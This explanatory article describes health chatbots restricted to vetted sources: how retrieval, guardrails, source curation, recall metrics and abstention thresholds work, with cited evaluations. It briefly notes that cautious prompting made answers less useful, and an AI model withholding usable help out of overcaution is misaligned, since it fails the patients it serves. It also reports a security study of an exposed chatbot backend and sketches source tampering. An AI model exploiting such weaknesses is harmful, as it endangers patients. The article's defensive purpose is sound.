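# Keeping health chatbots that answer from trusted sources safe and on topic

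## What is a health chatbot restricted to trusted sources, and why restrict it?

A restricted health chatbot is a program that answers health questions in ordinary language, using only documents that its operator has vetted. The operator may be a hospital, charity, health service or company. The documents, which may be clinical guidelines or patient leaflets, form the chatbot's trusted collection. Most such chatbots now run on a large language model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies word by word. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on the same kind of model, but without the restriction. They answer health questions from what they learned in training, sometimes with the help of a web search, and they also help with unrelated tasks such as tax returns.

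Two other kinds of program look similar. A symptom checker asks the user questions and returns a list of possible conditions, or advice on how soon to see a doctor. A therapy bot uses the conversation itself as treatment, for instance by leading the user through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. A restricted health chatbot has the more modest job of finding the right information and explaining it, much as a librarian might with a leaflet. Much of the difficulty with restricted chatbots arises because people still tell them about their symptoms, and sometimes their despair.

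### One question, from typing to answer

Suppose a diabetes charity has 300 leaflets and web pages, all checked by its nurses, and puts a chatbot on its website. A man types, "can i have a few beers with my diabetes tablets".

Long before he arrived, software cut the leaflets into passages of a paragraph or two so that it could later pick out only the relevant passage. A second, smaller AI model then turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (usually several hundred or more) that represents the text's meaning. That model has learned from many examples to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings.

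The man's question goes through the same embedding model, and the software compares the resulting list with the stored ones. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, *a* and *b*, treated as arrows from a common starting point. It equals *a · b* divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and much lower for unrelated texts. The charity's leaflet on alcohol may not contain the word "beers", and may have "sulphonylureas" where the man wrote "tablets". A search for matching words could therefore miss the leaflet, but a search by embedding will probably find it because its meaning is close to the question's.

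The software gives the language model the question and the nearest passages, say five. These come after the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is normally hidden from the user. The charity's system prompt might tell the model to write for adults with diabetes, use only the passages supplied, name the leaflet, avoid discussing doses, and say so when the passages don't contain an answer. The model might then reply that alcohol makes low blood sugar more likely in people who take certain diabetes tablets, including gliclazide. It might also advise against drinking on an empty stomach and say that a pharmacist can tell the user which kind of tablet they have. A link to the leaflet follows the answer.

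The answer passes through a guardrail before the man sees it. A guardrail is a check, separate from the model, that can block or redirect a question or an answer. It can be a word list, a small program that sorts texts into safe and unsafe, or a second language model that compares each statement in the answer with the passages. The charity could run one guardrail on the question and another on the answer.

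This design, in which software finds passages and a language model then writes from them, is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Building a RAG chatbot no longer takes a programmer. *Creating customized chatbots with ChatGPT to promote physical activity* (O'Malley, Halley and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs a paid ChatGPT account, a page of instructions and uploaded documents. Its worked example is an exercise coach for adults with type 2 diabetes, and the coach's system prompt instructs the model to rely only on the uploaded material.

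They also write that the upload allows the chatbot to rely exclusively on those sources, which is too strong. Uploading documents doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and the model follows the instruction to use only those documents most of the time, but not always. In their sample reply to a user who lacks motivation, the chatbot suggests short walks after meals and names no document, so a reader cannot tell whether the idea came from a guideline or from the model's training. The "only" in the definition of a restricted health chatbot therefore describes the operator's goal, and system prompts and guardrails bring the chatbot closer to it.

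### Why the model's own knowledge is a worry

Developers train a language model by showing it enormous amounts of text with the next word hidden and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its guesses improve. Further training on human judgements makes the replies more useful and polite. The resulting system is extremely good at continuing text as people would, but it produces true sentences only to the extent that they are the likelier continuation. Where the training text was thin or contradictory, the model still produces a next word, and it can write a false sentence as fluently and confidently as a true one. Researchers call this hallucination. *But it sounded confident*, a July 2026 paper on how people use chatbots' medical advice, points to the risk that users will act on an overconfident answer without asking a professional.

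Language models face some additional problems in medicine. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* that the internet has more old medical advice than new, and a model can favour whatever is most common in its training text. Some of the good literature is behind paywalls. Senior clinicians also pass on much of what they know to juniors without writing it down.

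The same team measured how often general chatbots give bad medical advice. They assembled 222 advice questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?", split almost evenly among internal medicine, children's health and women's health. Between September and December 2024, they put each question, with nothing added, to the public versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3 (mostly version 3.1), producing 888 answers. Licensed physicians (fifteen or sixteen; the paper gives both numbers) rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. An answer was acceptable if it matched what a board-certified doctor in the specialty would have written back to the patient.

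The physicians judged 21.6 percent of Claude's answers problematic, 27.5 percent of Gemini's, 31.5 percent of GPT-4o's and 43.2 percent of Llama's. Some of these were merely incomplete or badly written. The physicians labeled an answer "unsafe" only if it could harm a patient who acted on it. They found 5.0 percent of Claude's answers unsafe, and just over 13 percent of both GPT-4o's and Llama's. One of Gemini's answers allowed a mother to feed her baby milk expressed from a breast with herpes, an infection that often kills infants. Several chatbots recommended water for small babies, which can also be fatal.

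Only one physician rated each answer in the study, so a strict rater and a lenient one could have produced different totals. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable because the same physician rated all four answers to a question. Draelos and colleagues expect that doctors give unsafe answers far less than 5 percent of the time, but the study did not test any doctors.

A trusted collection is most likely to correct the plain falsehoods. If the charity's leaflet on feeding babies includes the advice that infants under six months should not have water, and the software finds it, the model only needs to restate it. The collection is also likely to supply missing warnings, as good leaflets usually have a paragraph on when to seek help. But the most common fault in the study was failing to ask the patient anything, and a leaflet cannot ask questions either. All four chatbots did badly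 on "What should you do when you're pregnant and you bleed?" because the answer depends on how far along the pregnancy is, and none of them dealt with that properly. The man with the beers has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the answer depends on which tablets he takes, and a restricted chatbot will find that out only if its operator has told it to ask.

### Does the case survive better models?

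Developers have since replaced all four of those models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test. In July 2026, the team put 150 questions about breathing and the lungs to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, again through the public websites and with no documents attached. Two respiratory physicians scored every answer blind against a standard fixed in advance, and a third settled the important disagreements. An acceptable answer had to be accurate and safe, mention the essential warning signs and direct the patient to the right level of care.

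ChatGPT-5.5 did this on 88.0 percent of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 81.3 percent and Grok 4.1 on 74.0 percent. Major safety errors, such as false reassurance or unsound advice about oxygen, appeared in 3.3, 6.0 and 10.0 percent of their answers, respectively. These figures can't be compared with the older ones to show a trend, because the questions come from a single specialty, the scoring is different, and Xiao and colleagues deliberately made a third of the questions emergencies. On those fifty emergencies, the chatbots recommended care that was not urgent enough in four, eight and eleven cases, respectively. On the fifty low-risk questions, which are probably closer to what a charity is asked each day, between 88 and 96 percent of answers were acceptable.

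Other recent results are mixed. HealthDay (2026) reported an audit in the journal *BMJ Open* in which Nicholas Tiller and colleagues found 49.6 percent of five chatbots' answers problematic. The figure was widely repeated, but the chatbots dated from February 2025 and the questions concerned subjects rife with misinformation, such as stem cells and vaccines. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explained that the team meant to put the models under strain, so the figure does not estimate how often an ordinary question gets a bad answer. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, from October 2026, reported more favorable results. Assessors rated answers to health questions from the forum Reddit, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did well in most of ten categories. They also did better than replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians in every category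 except referencing, though hurried forum posts are a low bar. Referencing was the only category in which both models fell short, and it is the one that a restricted chatbot should do best by design.

Error rates are a valid argument for restriction, though one that may weaken as general models improve. Another argument is that mistakes are easier to trace and correct. When the charity's chatbot gives a wrong answer, someone can check whether the mistake came from the leaflet or the model's reading of it, and if the leaflet is wrong, correct it that afternoon. Nobody outside the developer can do that with a fact a general model learned in training. The charity also needs to stand behind its chatbot's advice, which is hard when the advice changes. Xiao and colleagues asked every question twice, in separate conversations. For 6 percent of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 and 15 percent with Grok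 4.1, the two answers differed in ways that could change what a patient does. A fixed collection of sources doesn't eliminate that variation, but it lets the operator check the answers against those sources. Whether restricted chatbots do better than general ones has to be tested in trials.

### From charities to Apple

More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to OpenAI figures cited in the journal editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). The largest consumer companies are now interested in using vetted sources to answer such questions. In November 2026, Apple launched a study app in the United States with OpenEvidence, whose AI tool answers clinicians' questions from sources such as *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The study is open to as many as 200,000 adults aged 21 and over, who ask everyday health questions and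 see links to the peer-reviewed papers behind each reply. The app has guardrails to detect "certain concerning questions" and suggest that the person contact a provider, and Apple stresses that it is not for diagnosis or treatment.

It is less clear whether the app is a restricted health chatbot in the strict sense. The phrase "only using trusted medical research" comes from ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026); Apple's announcement does not contain the word "only". Participants may also share their heart rate, sleep or laboratory results, which then affect the answers. Apple uses its own technology to put research written for professionals into everyday language, and this second rewriting can omit a qualification.

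Apple wants to learn how well people understand and trust what they read, which is worth studying. In an Oxford study from February 2026, cited by ABC News, chatbots on their own identified the medical condition in nearly 95 percent of test cases, but everyday users who relied on them identified it less than 35 percent of the time, a gap that better sources alone do not address.

### What restriction gives up

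The most obvious drawback is that the chatbot can answer fewer questions. If the man goes on to ask whether beer is a problem with his blood pressure tablets, a general chatbot will try to answer and may well be right. The charity's chatbot should tell him that its leaflets do not cover this. A national leaflet also leaves out local details, such as his clinic's opening hours or the glucose sensors that his area pays for. The operator could let the chatbot search the web, but as O'Malley and colleagues note, that lets unreliable pages back in, while leaving the search off risks outdated advice.

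Restricting a chatbot to trusted sources also makes conversation worse. Leaflets are written for everybody, so a model that must stay close to them has less room to address a person's particular worry. Caution can make answers less useful even without this restriction. In *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions*, published in July 2026, a system prompt that reduced harmful answers also left patients with less they could act on.

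An operator who accepts these losses takes on three duties. The chatbot must answer from its sources, which means finding the right passage and adding nothing to it. It must stay on topic without doing harm, and bluntly refusing a question about chest pain, for example, can do harm. It must also detect distress. Suppose the man comes back an hour later and writes that he has stopped taking his tablets because he can't see the point any more. The search will find the leaflet on missed doses, but even an accurate summary of it won't help him.

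## Which sources count as trusted, and how are they kept correct?

A chatbot that accurately repeats a bad leaflet gives bad advice. Somebody has to choose and check the documents before the chatbot runs, and keep checking them for as long as the public can use it. Most of this work is older than AI, and operators can start by borrowing the routines that publishers of patient leaflets already use.

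### Who vouches for a document

An operator can approve a publisher and take in everything it produces, or have a qualified person read each document. Approving a publisher takes little work, even for thousands of pages, but the operator also takes in the publisher's mistakes. Reading each document is slow, and someone has to reread the documents when they change.

In the UK, operators who prefer to approve publishers can look for a quality mark called the PIF TICK. The Patient Information Forum, a membership body for people who produce health information, launched it in 2020. To earn the mark, a publisher must prove that it meets ten criteria, according to the Forum's *Setting standards for patient information*. *PIF TICK*, a page from CCLG, a children's cancer charity that holds the mark, lists the criteria, which include trained staff, reliable and up-to-date evidence, an identified need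 for the information and the involvement of patients in writing it.

The first criterion matters most for a chatbot because it concerns the process behind the leaflet. In the Patient Information Forum's *PIF TICK Criteria at a glance* (2024), this criterion requires one named person to be accountable for the quality of all the organisation's health information. Staff must keep track of versions and archive old ones, record conflicts of interest and what they did about them, and sign off the finished leaflet. The organisation must also review the whole process every year. Terrence Higgins Trust, a charity for HIV and sexual health, describes such a process on its website, from deciding that a leaflet is needed to archiving it.

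The Patient Information Forum reassesses its members every year and revises its criteria every two years, according to its *Validating the PIF TICK*. Its *Information assessments* describes spot checks on members who have held the mark for at least two years. The Forum picks these members at random and examines material they have published to see whether the approved process works in practice.

The mark is good evidence that a publisher works carefully, but it doesn't mean that an outside assessor has read every sentence of every leaflet. It also applies only to the leaflet as its producers finished it. Even if a chatbot draws only on certified leaflets, its answers are not certified, because nobody has approved the language model's rewording.

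The Forum wants the government to go further. In November 2026 it published an open letter to Kanishka Narayan, the UK's Minister for Artificial Intelligence, signed by 115 health charities and membership organisations, including Cancer Research UK and the British Heart Foundation. The Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information* sets out the requests. The signatories want the government to bring AI companies, regulators, the health system and patient groups together to agree minimum safety standards, and to monitor how AI-generated health information affects patients. They want AI systems in the UK to prioritise verified sources from the National Health Service (NHS) and accredited British publishers, warn users that AI-written information may be wrong, and direct people to services that can help. They also ask for guidance on high-risk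 topics.

General AI products seem to be the main target. The Forum mentions a survey in which almost half of the members who responded had seen errors about their own subject in Google's AI overviews, the summaries above its search results. The survey counted organisations that had noticed a mistake, so it doesn't show how often the overviews are wrong. Sophie Randall, the Forum's director, had already argued for regulation in May, in *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework* (Randall, 2026). She criticised companies for releasing tools in a highly competitive market while those tools were still "learning on the job".

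For the operator of a restricted chatbot, the most useful request is for an official way to verify UK health sources, "building on initiatives such as the PIF TICK". The Forum runs the PIF TICK, so it has an interest in this proposal. The proposal is still reasonable, because each operator now has to decide alone which publishers to trust, and a small charity may have nobody with the time to do that well.

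### What to record about each document

If the diabetes charity approves its leaflet on alcohol, it should store some facts about the leaflet, called metadata, along with the text. A sensible record might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the alcohol leaflet | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The charity's nursing team | Appears under the answer, so that the user can judge the source |
| Version and dates | Version 4, approved March 2025, next review March 2028 | Reminds staff when a review is due |
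| Audience | Adults with type 2 diabetes | Keeps adult advice out of answers about children |
| Country | United Kingdom | Excludes advice written for other health systems |
| Language | English and Welsh | Lets the chatbot link to the approved translation |
| Status | Live | Excludes the leaflet from searches once staff change it to "withdrawn" |

The software can filter passages by these fields before it compares any embeddings, so that it drops those with the wrong country or a "withdrawn" status and ranks only the rest. This requires each passage to have its own copy of the record. For example, a paragraph about doses from a children's leaflet may not contain the word "child", and once the software has separated it from its title, only the record shows that the doses are for children.

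### A worked case from South Carolina

*A Safety-First Gateway Architecture for Trusted Public Health Resource Navigation* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes a working prototype of a chatbot that helps people in South Carolina find resources on the health of mothers and children. The public can use it without an account. Its trusted collection has 269 records of public resources and 51 medical terms. The Institute for Families in Society compiled the list, and reviewers checked each item with advice from experts in the field. Each record includes the resource's title, web address, theme, audience, format, available languages and the organisation behind it, along with the reviewers' comments.

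That is more care than many websites take over their links, and the reviewers' comments are a particularly good idea because they let a later editor see why an item was included. But Torkian and Zhou leave three things to future work: formal criteria for including resources, a schedule for rechecking them, and a procedure for withdrawing them. They acknowledge that the prototype does not verify whether every resource is accurate, complete or current. The fields they list also don't include a review date, which makes it hard to find the records that most need attention.

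The missing criteria also affect users. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Reliability of information* advises the public to check how a health gateway chose its sources and decide whether they agree with its approach. A visitor to the South Carolina site can see who published a resource but has no formal criteria to check.

Torkian and Zhou tested the prototype on five scenarios, including a request for a resource, an off-topic question and an emergency, and it met the criterion for each. These tests checked that the parts worked but did not measure whether the answers were correct. Torkian and Zhou warn that a link to a source lets a reader trace an answer but does not guarantee that the answer is right.

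One person could check all 269 records once a year alongside other work, at about five a week. Deciding what that person should do when they find a problem with a record is harder.

### When two approved sources disagree

Suppose the diabetes charity adds some leaflets from a local hospital. Its own leaflet on low blood sugar recommends 15 grams of fast-acting sugar, and the hospital's recommends 20. A user types "sugar low what do i take". Both passages cover the same topic in nearly the same words, so both score highly, with cosine similarities to the question of perhaps 0.84 and 0.82. The difference in scores comes from the wording and doesn't indicate which amount is better.

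The language model now has both passages. It might repeat the first figure, or give both without explanation, or write "15 to 20 grams", a range that neither publisher approved. Someone who asks twice may get two different answers. The difference is small here, but the same thing can happen with advice on when to go to hospital.

The charity can prevent this by finding the conflict first and having a clinician choose one version. Conflicts are difficult to find because three hundred leaflets make 44,850 possible pairs, too many for anyone to read side by side. Software can shorten the list by flagging passages that are close in meaning but come from different leaflets, and a nurse can then read only those. Where nobody can settle a conflict quickly, the charity can rank its publishers, so that a national guideline takes priority over a hospital leaflet. Where specialists themselves disagree,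 the charity can use the system prompt to instruct the model to give both recommendations and name who made each, so that the user knows the question is unsettled.

### When a guideline changes

Until 2016, official UK advice was that men should not regularly drink more than three to four units of alcohol a day. The chief medical officers then replaced it with a limit of 14 units a week for both men and women. Four units a day adds up to 28 a week, twice the new limit. If the charity's collection still has a leaflet from 2015, the question about "a few beers" will match that leaflet as well as it matches the current one.

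The chatbot searches passages and embeddings that the software made earlier, so it can still use the old leaflet after the charity takes it off the website. The charity has to mark the leaflet as withdrawn, delete its passages from the search, and add the new version. Staff then need to look for other leaflets that quote the old limit, such as one on holidays or heart disease. They should also ask the chatbot a few questions about alcohol and read the answers. The old leaflet should be archived outside the search, so that if someone complains about an answer from last spring, the charity can check what the chatbot was using at the time.

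An operator that publishes its own guidance still has to update its chatbot when the guidance changes. Fortune (2024) reported that SARAH, the World Health Organization's chatbot, gave out-of-date information, and the organisation said it was checking whether updates were lagging.

### When advice is right in one country only

Randall complained in the Forum's November announcement that AI answers often rely on American sources that may be irrelevant in the UK. For example, British diabetes leaflets give blood sugar in millimoles per litre and American ones in milligrams per decilitre, so the usual British threshold for low blood sugar, 4, is about 72 in American units. Drug names, emergency numbers and screening ages also differ. Even an accurate American leaflet can direct a British reader to a service that doesn't exist in the UK.

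The country field deals with most of this, provided the chatbot has the right country for the user. A charity can state that its chatbot covers the UK and have every answer mention it, since people abroad will find the website too. A chatbot that serves several countries has to ask users where they live. It can't rely on their language, because someone who writes in Spanish may well live in Texas. The South Carolina gateway avoids much of this problem by covering a single state.

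### When the publisher itself is in dispute

The fixes so far depend on knowing which sources to trust, and for vaccines in the United States that has become harder. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, was for decades an obvious choice for any trusted collection. In November 2025 it changed its web page on vaccines and autism to suggest that vaccines might cause autism, as Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) angrily reported. Large studies in several countries have found no such link. The Pain News Network's *New Autism Guidance on CDC Website Angers Health Experts* quotes Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and physician, who called any statement that childhood vaccines cause autism "wrong, irresponsible". Leading autism organisations also condemned the page.

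The dispute has since spread to the vaccination schedule. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the administration was working to carry out a presidential order on childhood vaccines. President Trump had publicly blamed the vaccines for a rise in autism, but research under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had not produced evidence of a link. Many paediatricians now feel they can't send families to the CDC for information, and some are writing their own, according to *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026).

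If an operator had approved the CDC as a publisher and let software fetch its pages automatically, the chatbot would have started using the new autism page without anyone deciding that it should. An operator who had stored a dated copy of the old page would have kept the old advice until someone compared the two versions. A stored copy can become outdated, but it lets a person decide whether to accept a publisher's change before it affects the chatbot's answers.

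The US government both runs the chatbot America.gov and publishes the sources it answers from. The White House launched it on September 29, 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". It draws on more than 29,000 sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). At launch it only provided information, with forms and applications to follow from 2027. Most questions will concern benefits and fees, where the government is plainly the right source, but it is less clearly the right source on health.

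Céline Gounder, a physician and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other health subjects. Her article, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, appeared the day after the chatbot launched and reported both right and wrong answers. The chatbot's health answers cited agencies run by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., including the CDC. On launch day, Kennedy told a summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

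A guardrail that compares answers with source passages can catch a model that departs from its source, but it will pass an answer that faithfully repeats a false source. A large collection can also hold pages from before and after a policy change, and the answer then depends on which page the search finds.

An operator can also change a chatbot's answers without changing its source documents. The US government's chatbot, America.gov, at first contradicted some of Trump's false claims, including his claim to have won the 2020 election. Legum (2026) reported in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that its behaviour changed within hours of the launch. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot stopped addressing certain political questions while still debunking other claims, which led to speculation that the administration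 had intervened. Users could not have seen this change from the list of official sources. Operators who want to be trusted should publish a record of changes to the chatbot's instructions as well as to its documents.

A false claim is more dangerous when it carries a respected name. *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026), from the American health policy organisation KFF, points to recent research in which people were more willing to share false claims that came with an authoritative source. Restricted chatbots attach a source to nearly everything they say, so approving everything from a publisher is too loose a rule for contested subjects. The operator needs a qualified person to check each page on these subjects against the evidence and what other medical bodies say, and to record why they chose it. Some users will disagree with the choice, but they can see who made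 it and why.

### Who can read or alter the collection

This editorial care depends on control over the files. Madrid-García and Rujas (2026), in *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, examined a public chatbot for patients that drew on eight vetted documents, withholding its name and the disease it covered. Using an ordinary web browser and no password, they could read the full text of all eight documents, the system prompt and the 1,000 most recent conversations with patients. The conversations spanned several months and several languages. They contained no names, but people share private information with health chatbots.

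According to its published description, the chatbot kept no chat histories and used a purpose-built, version-controlled system prompt that AI specialists had validated. The actual prompt was short and generic, with none of the safety instructions that this description implied. Madrid-García and Rujas reported this to the developers in April 2026, who took the chatbot offline to repair it.

The chatbot had mostly deflected direct requests to reveal its system prompt. The weakness was in the website around the model, so anyone who tested the chatbot only by talking to it would have thought it fairly secure. One chatbot isn't enough to tell how common the problem is.

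If a charity's collection contains only leaflets that are already public, it hardly matters whether outsiders can read it, but it matters a great deal if the collection includes unpublished clinical notes or patients' own accounts. In either case, it is worse if outsiders can change the text. If someone changed "15 grams" to "50 grams" in one passage, the charity's chatbot would give the wrong figure under the charity's name, with a link to a leaflet that still had the right one. Madrid-García and Rujas only read what they found, so their study doesn't show whether an outsider could have edited those eight documents.

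To address both risks, they recommend that operators require a login for every administrative function and give each member of staff only the access their job needs. Operators should also keep versions of the sources that an auditor can trace, and send only the answer and its citations to the user's browser. Outside specialists should test the system before launch and periodically afterwards. The South Carolina gateway already keeps the public away from its records, which staff manage through separate institutional accounts, but the prototype does not yet have separate roles for curators and administrators.

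A small operator, such as a charity, can add a cheap safeguard against unapproved changes to its sources. When a nurse signs off a leaflet, for each passage software can compute a hash, a short code that changes if even one character changes. The charity stores the codes where the chatbot's administrators cannot edit them, and a program recomputes them every night. If a passage no longer matches its stored code, the program removes it from the search until the nurse has looked at it.

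## How does the chatbot find the right passage and recognise when it has none?

The software has to find the few passages in the collection that answer a question, and recognise when there are none. The search alone doesn't show when there are none. As Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, a search by meaning always returns the nearest passages, even when the answer lies outside the collection. If someone asks the diabetes charity's chatbot about car insurance, the search will still return five passages on diabetes.

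### Cutting documents into passages

An embedding represents a passage as one list of numbers. If a passage covers alcohol, driving and holidays, its embedding blends the three and may not be very close to that of a question about any one of them. Very short passages match questions more precisely, but they lose the headings and neighbouring sentences that show who the advice is for. A sensible operator splits leaflets at headings or paragraph breaks, lets neighbouring passages overlap by a sentence or two, and copies the leaflet's title and the heading into every passage.

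Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of passage size in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*. They used The Heart Hub, a Canadian website for people with heart failure and their carers, and 109 test questions, 66 of which had a plain factual answer on the site. For those 66, the ten best paragraphs contained 87 percent of the sentences in the reference answers, while the thirty best single sentences contained 72 percent. The language model's answers to these questions also included more of the words in the reference answers when it had whole web pages (75 percent) than when it had extracts (63 percent). That model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is now old, and newer models handle long texts more easily. A charity with short leaflets could therefore search by passage and then give the model the entire leaflet.

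### Searching by word and by meaning

Keyword search is the older method. Its standard formula, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Rare words add more points than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages lose points because they match more words by chance. Keyword search is good at finding exact names. A user who types "gliclazide" wants passages containing that word, but an embedding model may place gliclazide very near other diabetes drugs. Keyword search fails, however, when the user writes "beers" and the leaflet has "alcohol".

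An embedding search can bridge that gap by ranking passages by their cosine similarity to the question. For a question *q* and a passage *d*, this is (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| × |*d*|). To get *q* · *d*, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The length |*q*| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in *q*. Suppose that embeddings had only three numbers, and that the question about beers were (2, 1, 2), a passage on alcohol (2, 2, 1) and a passage on foot care (2, −2, 1). Each has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. For the alcohol passage, *q* · *d* is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. For the foot care passage, it is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44. Many programs use the cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity. The distances here are 0.11 for the alcohol passage and 0.56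 for the foot care passage, so the alcohol passage is the better match because its distance is smaller.

Word search and embedding search fail on different questions, so it makes sense to combine them. Setiawan (2026) did this in the experiments for *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, weighting BM25 and embedding scores equally and keeping the top five passages.

A reranker can then put the candidates in a better order. An embedding model processes each passage before anyone asks a question, so its representation of the passage can't depend on the question. A reranker processes the question and one passage together and scores the pair. This is usually more accurate, but the reranker must score passages again for every question, so in a large collection the software reranks only a shortlist of perhaps fifty candidates.

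### Measuring the search: recall at k

Recall at *k* is the share of questions for which the right document is among the first *k* results. If the charity tries 100 questions that its leaflets answer, and the right leaflet is in the top five for 85 of them, recall at 5 is 0.85. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on their factual questions.

| Method | Recall at 3 | Recall at 5 | Recall at 7 |
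|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| MiniLM (small general embedding model) | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| TAS-B (embedding model trained for search) | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| BioBERT (model trained on biomedical text) | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| MedCPT (reranker trained on medical searches) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

BioBERT, which was trained on medical text, did far worse at finding the right passage than a method that counts words. MedCPT was trained on 255 million pairs of searches and articles from PubMed, the database of medical research. For an operator choosing a model, training in search seems to matter more than training in medicine.

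These scores probably overstate how well the search works. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the test questions from the website's own pages, so their wording is likely to be closer to the site's than a patient's would be. Zhang and colleagues report that their system had trouble with lay terms and with abbreviations such as "HF" for heart failure. An operator should measure recall on questions from its own users. A follow-up question such as "and how often?" also gives the search almost nothing to match, but the language model can first use the earlier conversation to rewrite it as a full question.

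A larger *k* can raise recall and never lowers it, but it also gives the model more passages that are related to the subject without answering the question. Even with recall of 0.94, the model would receive about four of the 66 questions without the page that answers them.

### A worked design: the cervical cancer chatbot

Olorunfemi, Rashid and Khashayar (2026) describe a complete small system in *A Multilingual AI-Driven Conversational System for Cervical Cancer Awareness and Risk Assessment*. Its trusted collection has 14 passages, eight in English and six in Spanish, each about 60 to 130 words. The team wrote the English ones from guidance by the World Health Organization, the CDC and the American Cancer Society, and stored the source's web address with each. They kept the collection small because they cared more about avoiding unverified answers than about covering many topics.

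When a woman asks a question, an embedding model turns it into 384 numbers. The software finds the four nearest passages, preferring her language, and discards any at a cosine distance greater than 0.70. It sends the remaining passages to the language model, GPT-4o mini, with an instruction to answer only from them. If none remain, the model is instructed to say that it has no verified information on the topic.

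On 50 test questions, recall at 3 was 0.91, but three passages picked at random from the eight English ones would include any given passage 38 percent of the time. Precision at 3, the share of returned passages that were relevant, was 0.88. With roughly one English passage per topic, the team almost certainly counted passages that were only near the subject to reach that figure. Two clinicians found factual errors in 4 of 50 answers with retrieval and in 14 of 50 without it. Because the samples are so small, the true error rates could be anywhere from 3 to 19 percent with retrieval and from 18 to 42 percent without it.

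Olorunfemi and colleagues also tried questions that the collection doesn't cover, such as those about particular chemotherapy regimens, but they report no separate score for these or for the 0.70 limit. The limit may also work differently across languages. The collection has no Yoruba passages, so the software compares a Yoruba question with English text, using an embedding model trained mainly on English. The question could be more than 0.70 away from the right passage, and the chatbot would then tell the woman that it has no information when it does.

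An operator can choose the limit by experiment. Suppose the diabetes charity collects 1,000 real questions, and a nurse finds that the leaflets answer 800 of them. Of the other 200, suppose the model wrongly answers half of those that reach it with passages attached. The invented numbers below show how three limits might compare.

| Greatest distance allowed | Covered questions left unanswered | Uncovered questions that reach the model | Wrong answers to uncovered questions |
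|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 16 | 140 | 70 |
| 0.55 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.40 | 240 | 10 | 5 |

Tightening the limit from 0.70 to 0.55 prevents 45 wrong answers but leaves 64 more people without an answer they could have had. Tightening it further to 0.40 prevents only 20 more wrong answers and leaves another 160 people without an answer. The right limit depends on the subject, and the charity might well set a stricter one for questions about pregnancy than for questions about recipes. The charity also has to repeat the experiment if it changes its embedding model, because a distance of 0.55 in one model may correspond to 0.40 in another.

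### A relevant passage may still not answer the question

If a man asks whether he can drink beer with his *blood pressure* tablets, the charity's passage on alcohol and diabetes tablets is very close to his question but doesn't answer it. No limit on distance will solve this, because distance measures whether two texts are about similar things, and the operator needs to know whether the passage answers the question.

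Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined this distinction in *Sufficient Context*, which many later papers build on. A question and its passages have sufficient context if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the passages. Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory are insufficient. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two members of the team, give the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage on what a 404 error means and how mistyped addresses cause it is highly relevant but insufficient, because it does not name the laboratory, CERN.

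This definition of sufficient context doesn't require the answer to be true. A leaflet with the old alcohol limit is sufficient context for a question about the limit, even though it leads to the wrong answer. Joren and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a program that checks for sufficiency while a user waits has no true answer to compare with.

People labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages by whether the passage had enough information to answer the question, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the labels 93 percent of the time. So a good model can judge whether a passage is sufficient when that is its only task. Models of the same generation did much worse when asked to answer the questions. When the passage was insufficient, five models declined to answer between 50 and 73 percent of the time and gave wrong answers between 15 and 40 percent of the time.

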